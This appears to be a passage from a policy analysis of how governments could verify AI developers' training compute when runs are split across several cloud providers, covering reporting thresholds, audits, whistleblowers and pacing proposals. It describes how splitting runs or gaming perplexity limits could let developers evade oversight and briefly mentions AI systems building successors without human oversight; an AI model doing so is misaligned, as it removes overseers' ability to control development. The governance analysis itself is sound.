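Checking a known developer starts with its declaration. Each provider can compare the share the developer declared for it with its own bills, without knowing about the other providers. But the agency also needs a way to notice any provider the developer leaves out.

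Finding an unknown developer has to start from something a provider notices. If providers report only customers whose training passes the threshold on their own machines, a split can leave every provider with nothing to report. As shown earlier, this can happen only when the model's total compute is within a few multiples of the threshold. OpenAI's largest models are well above that range, but OpenAI is already known. The developers most likely to be unknown are new companies whose first big model has only just crossed the threshold, and an ordinary split could hide those models.

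There are probably few such companies at present. On the earlier figures, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, which is hard to raise and spend unnoticed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the concentration of computing power in a few companies among the features that make verification possible. A start-up also has less need for five suppliers than OpenAI does. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so more unfamiliar companies will be able to cross any fixed threshold.

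### Six cases

A large American developer training the three-provider model under the 2023 order would have known its total compute and had a duty to report. The Commerce Department could have demanded records from anyone if it doubted the developer's answers. The order's planned duty for cloud providers applied only to foreign customers, so A and B would have reported nothing about this developer. The government would still have had the developer's figures, but would have lacked a routine check on them.

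Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, responded to the September 2024 proposal on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Chaudhry recommended that developers report which hardware they used for training, that cloud providers report the type and number of chips in their data centres, and that large American cloud customers identify themselves and describe what they intended to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security could then have compared the answers. Heim and colleagues also want providers to keep and validate records on American customers, to complement the developers' duties. Splitting training across providers would not weaken either proposal much if the developer had already declared its total compute.

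The same developer has no federal duty to report in December 2026, and state laws don't require it to report its total compute. The second premise is therefore false, and the third is about a report that doesn't exist. If cloud providers had to report on American customers, their figures would be the only ones the federal government routinely received, and their being partial would matter a great deal. But providers have no such duty either. The obvious first step would be to restore the developer's duty, because one report from the developer would be more useful than partial reports from five providers.

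The argument is weakest for a French developer that rents from American providers. The September 2024 proposal would normally have left it out, and the January 2024 proposal would have covered it only through its cloud providers. As described earlier, A and B could both have concluded in good faith that they had nothing to report, and the US government would have learned nothing. If the developer intended to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission of the full 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but the United States would benefit only if the Commission shared that notice.

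A California start-up with $300 million from investors and almost no revenue might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, split equally among three providers. Each provider would bill about 46 million chip-hours for 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so no share would cross the threshold. The start-up would be a frontier developer under state law, but most of the duties wouldn't apply because its revenue would fall below the revenue test. Dropping that test would apply those duties to the start-up, but it wouldn't reveal to the state a start-up that failed to comply, whereas provider reports with a low enough limit might.

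Whether a developer must report a model it keeps for internal use depends on whether the duty begins with training or with release. The 2023 order and the September 2024 proposal applied to training, so developers would have had to report internal models like any others. Most of the disclosures in the state laws come at release. A cloud provider sees the same chips and power use whether or not the developer releases the model, so provider records are more useful under laws that impose duties at release, although a law that applied from the start of training would be a more direct solution.

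A developer can also fail to report because of an honest miscount. Suppose the developer of the three-provider model makes the multiply-accumulate mistake described earlier and halves its total to 7.5 × 10^25. It concludes that it is below the American threshold and files nothing. Its three providers have billed 105 million chip-hours between them. If the halved total were right, the chips would have run at only 20% of their peak speed. An official with both the total and the chip-hours might find that low enough to ask about, but the official has neither number because the developer filed no report.

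Provider figures are even less useful if the mistake is about what to count. If a developer wrongly leaves out its private synthetic data, finding the error would require the developer's own records, because C's records don't connect that data to the model.

### Other checks on a developer's figure

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the kind of records an auditor would need. A developer would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip, and the code and data involved in research. It would classify the jobs and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The aim is to show how much computing goes into making AI more capable, but the same log could show which jobs contributed to a particular model, information that no cloud provider has.

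Dean and Larsen think that companies under pressure could find ways around the basic version, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. One of their main worries is external compute, which a company's own log might not capture. They recommend that developers explicitly state that they aren't using any. An auditor could check this by asking cloud providers for the developer's total bill, much as financial auditors write to a company's banks to confirm its balances. Each provider would only need to know its own chip-hours.

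Some outside checking has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This checking is voluntary, and it covers a company that already discloses more about its computing than the law requires.

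Employees are another source. Chaudhry recommended a confidential channel through which workers could contact the Bureau directly, partly for cases where a company's report misrepresents their findings. An engineer who moved a model from A to B knows about the move, which neither provider can establish alone. But whistleblowers need to realise that something is wrong, so they are more likely to expose a deliberate lie than a miscount that everyone on the team believes.

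Penalties for false statements also work best against deliberate lies, though they encourage care as well. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and later move them to financial filings or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then want to be very sure of the numbers. These penalties currently do little for training compute, because most American disclosure requirements don't cover it. A company that mistakenly thinks it is below the threshold also makes no statement, so it can't be penalized for a false one.

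Outsiders can use public data to estimate a developer's computing power without its cooperation, but only roughly. Epoch AI (2026) estimates who owns the world's AI chips from NVIDIA's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. It attributes Google's and Amazon's own chips to Google and Amazon, so its figures give little indication of how many of them Anthropic uses. Estimating use is difficult too, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on services hosted by their cloud partners, and it is debatable whether to count those chips as the developer's (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). The two companies have accounted for the revenue and costs of these services differently.

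Such estimates can show that a company has enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, but not whether it has done one. Power use is easier to observe from outside. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a cluster of 100,000 draws 140 megawatts, which is hard to overlook. If the same chips are split equally among three providers, each provider's share draws about 47 megawatts, possibly inside buildings that serve many other customers. Splitting the work therefore also makes a run harder to discover from public data.

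### If compute is the wrong trigger

Hyperdimensional argues that compute thresholds can't last. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including small ones. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare small companies, they miss models that achieve the same results with less computation. The essay notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which it puts at 1.8 trillion parameters, on key benchmarks 18 months after GPT-4's release. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations is stronger evidence, since some of those models advanced the frontier.

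If this is right, it seems odd to worry about whether a cloud provider can tell 9 × 10^25 operations from 1.1 × 10^26. An ordinary split can hide only models fairly close to the threshold, and a model just above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) offers a more modest defence. It recommends using compute to identify models that might be risky, which would then face notification requirements, tests and risk assessments. Regulators would update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. A first filter doesn't have to be very precise, because an unnecessary notice is little work for a developer. Missing a model can be worse, especially if the government hasn't dealt with its developer before and nobody examines the model for another reason.

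The June 2026 executive order provides for testing what models can do, which avoids the arguments about counting compute. But a government can't test a model it doesn't know about, and the order relies on developers to volunteer. A large computing bill would remain one of the few signs of an undeclared model visible outside the company, and splitting the training across providers would make that sign harder to interpret.

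### Would the November 2026 proposals need cloud providers' figures?

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published ideas in November for limiting the pace of AI development.

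In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building ever better successors without human oversight), and pacing of the frontier more generally. Risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators depend on access to the developer, so they don't require a cloud provider's records. Embedded evaluators could examine the developer's computing across all its suppliers.

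The speed limit might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A cloud provider could do little to help enforce this wait, because it can see that its chips are busy but not which model is running on them or what the model is working on.

Amodei would also let the government block risky training, and cloud providers could matter more for that. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could enforce the rules by restricting computing power for customers that break them. If a developer uses three providers, the government would have to give all three the same instruction. To do so, it would need a complete list of the developer's providers more than it would need their operation counts.

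The outline would leave the state laws in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal bill should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further. The 10^26 threshold could therefore remain in California, New York and Illinois even if Congress adopts a different one.

OpenAI's suggestion uses different measurements, including perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits using these measurements and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, also want safeguards in place before each step up.

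Perplexity captures improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who considers it a much better guide than compute alone for this reason. But a cloud provider can't measure perplexity, because that requires the model itself and a set of test text, not just billing data.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit but point out that developers could game it. Their deliberately silly example is a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and so comply with any limit. They conclude that, without good faith, somebody competent has to inspect the training methods and data. Auditors inside the developer would need to do this, though a provider's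 records could help show whether the developer had declared all its large pre-training runs.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures for pre-training loss, another way of expressing perplexity. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

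A perplexity limit would cover the training stage that cloud providers recognise best. If it did push developers towards reinforcement learning, which providers recognise worst, providers would see less of the training that matters.

Cloud providers' figures are most needed for proposals that restrict how developers use their chips. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that a temporary pause might require companies to use all their computing for inference (running finished models). Such a rule has no compute threshold, so if A saw a pre-training run on its machines, it would have found a violation, whatever was happening at B. Reinforcement learning would again be the difficult case.

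The November compute reallocation scheme would instead cap the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable, perhaps at 15%. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that nearly any approach to slowing development benefits from verified figures on computing, because a company could otherwise follow the rule on some of its machines and hide or misreport the rest. Cloud providers are well suited to checking the total under this scheme. The cap applies to the whole company, so nobody has to work out which operations belong to which model, and providers already bill by the chip-hour.

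The developer's total would still have to include every provider. Suppose a developer discloses a million chips and uses 150,000 of them, or 15%, for this kind of research. If it also has 50,000 chips at a provider it didn't list, all doing the same research, the true figure is 200,000 out of 1,050,000, or about 19%. The bills from the listed providers would match the disclosure, so an auditor would find the difference only with information from the unlisted provider.
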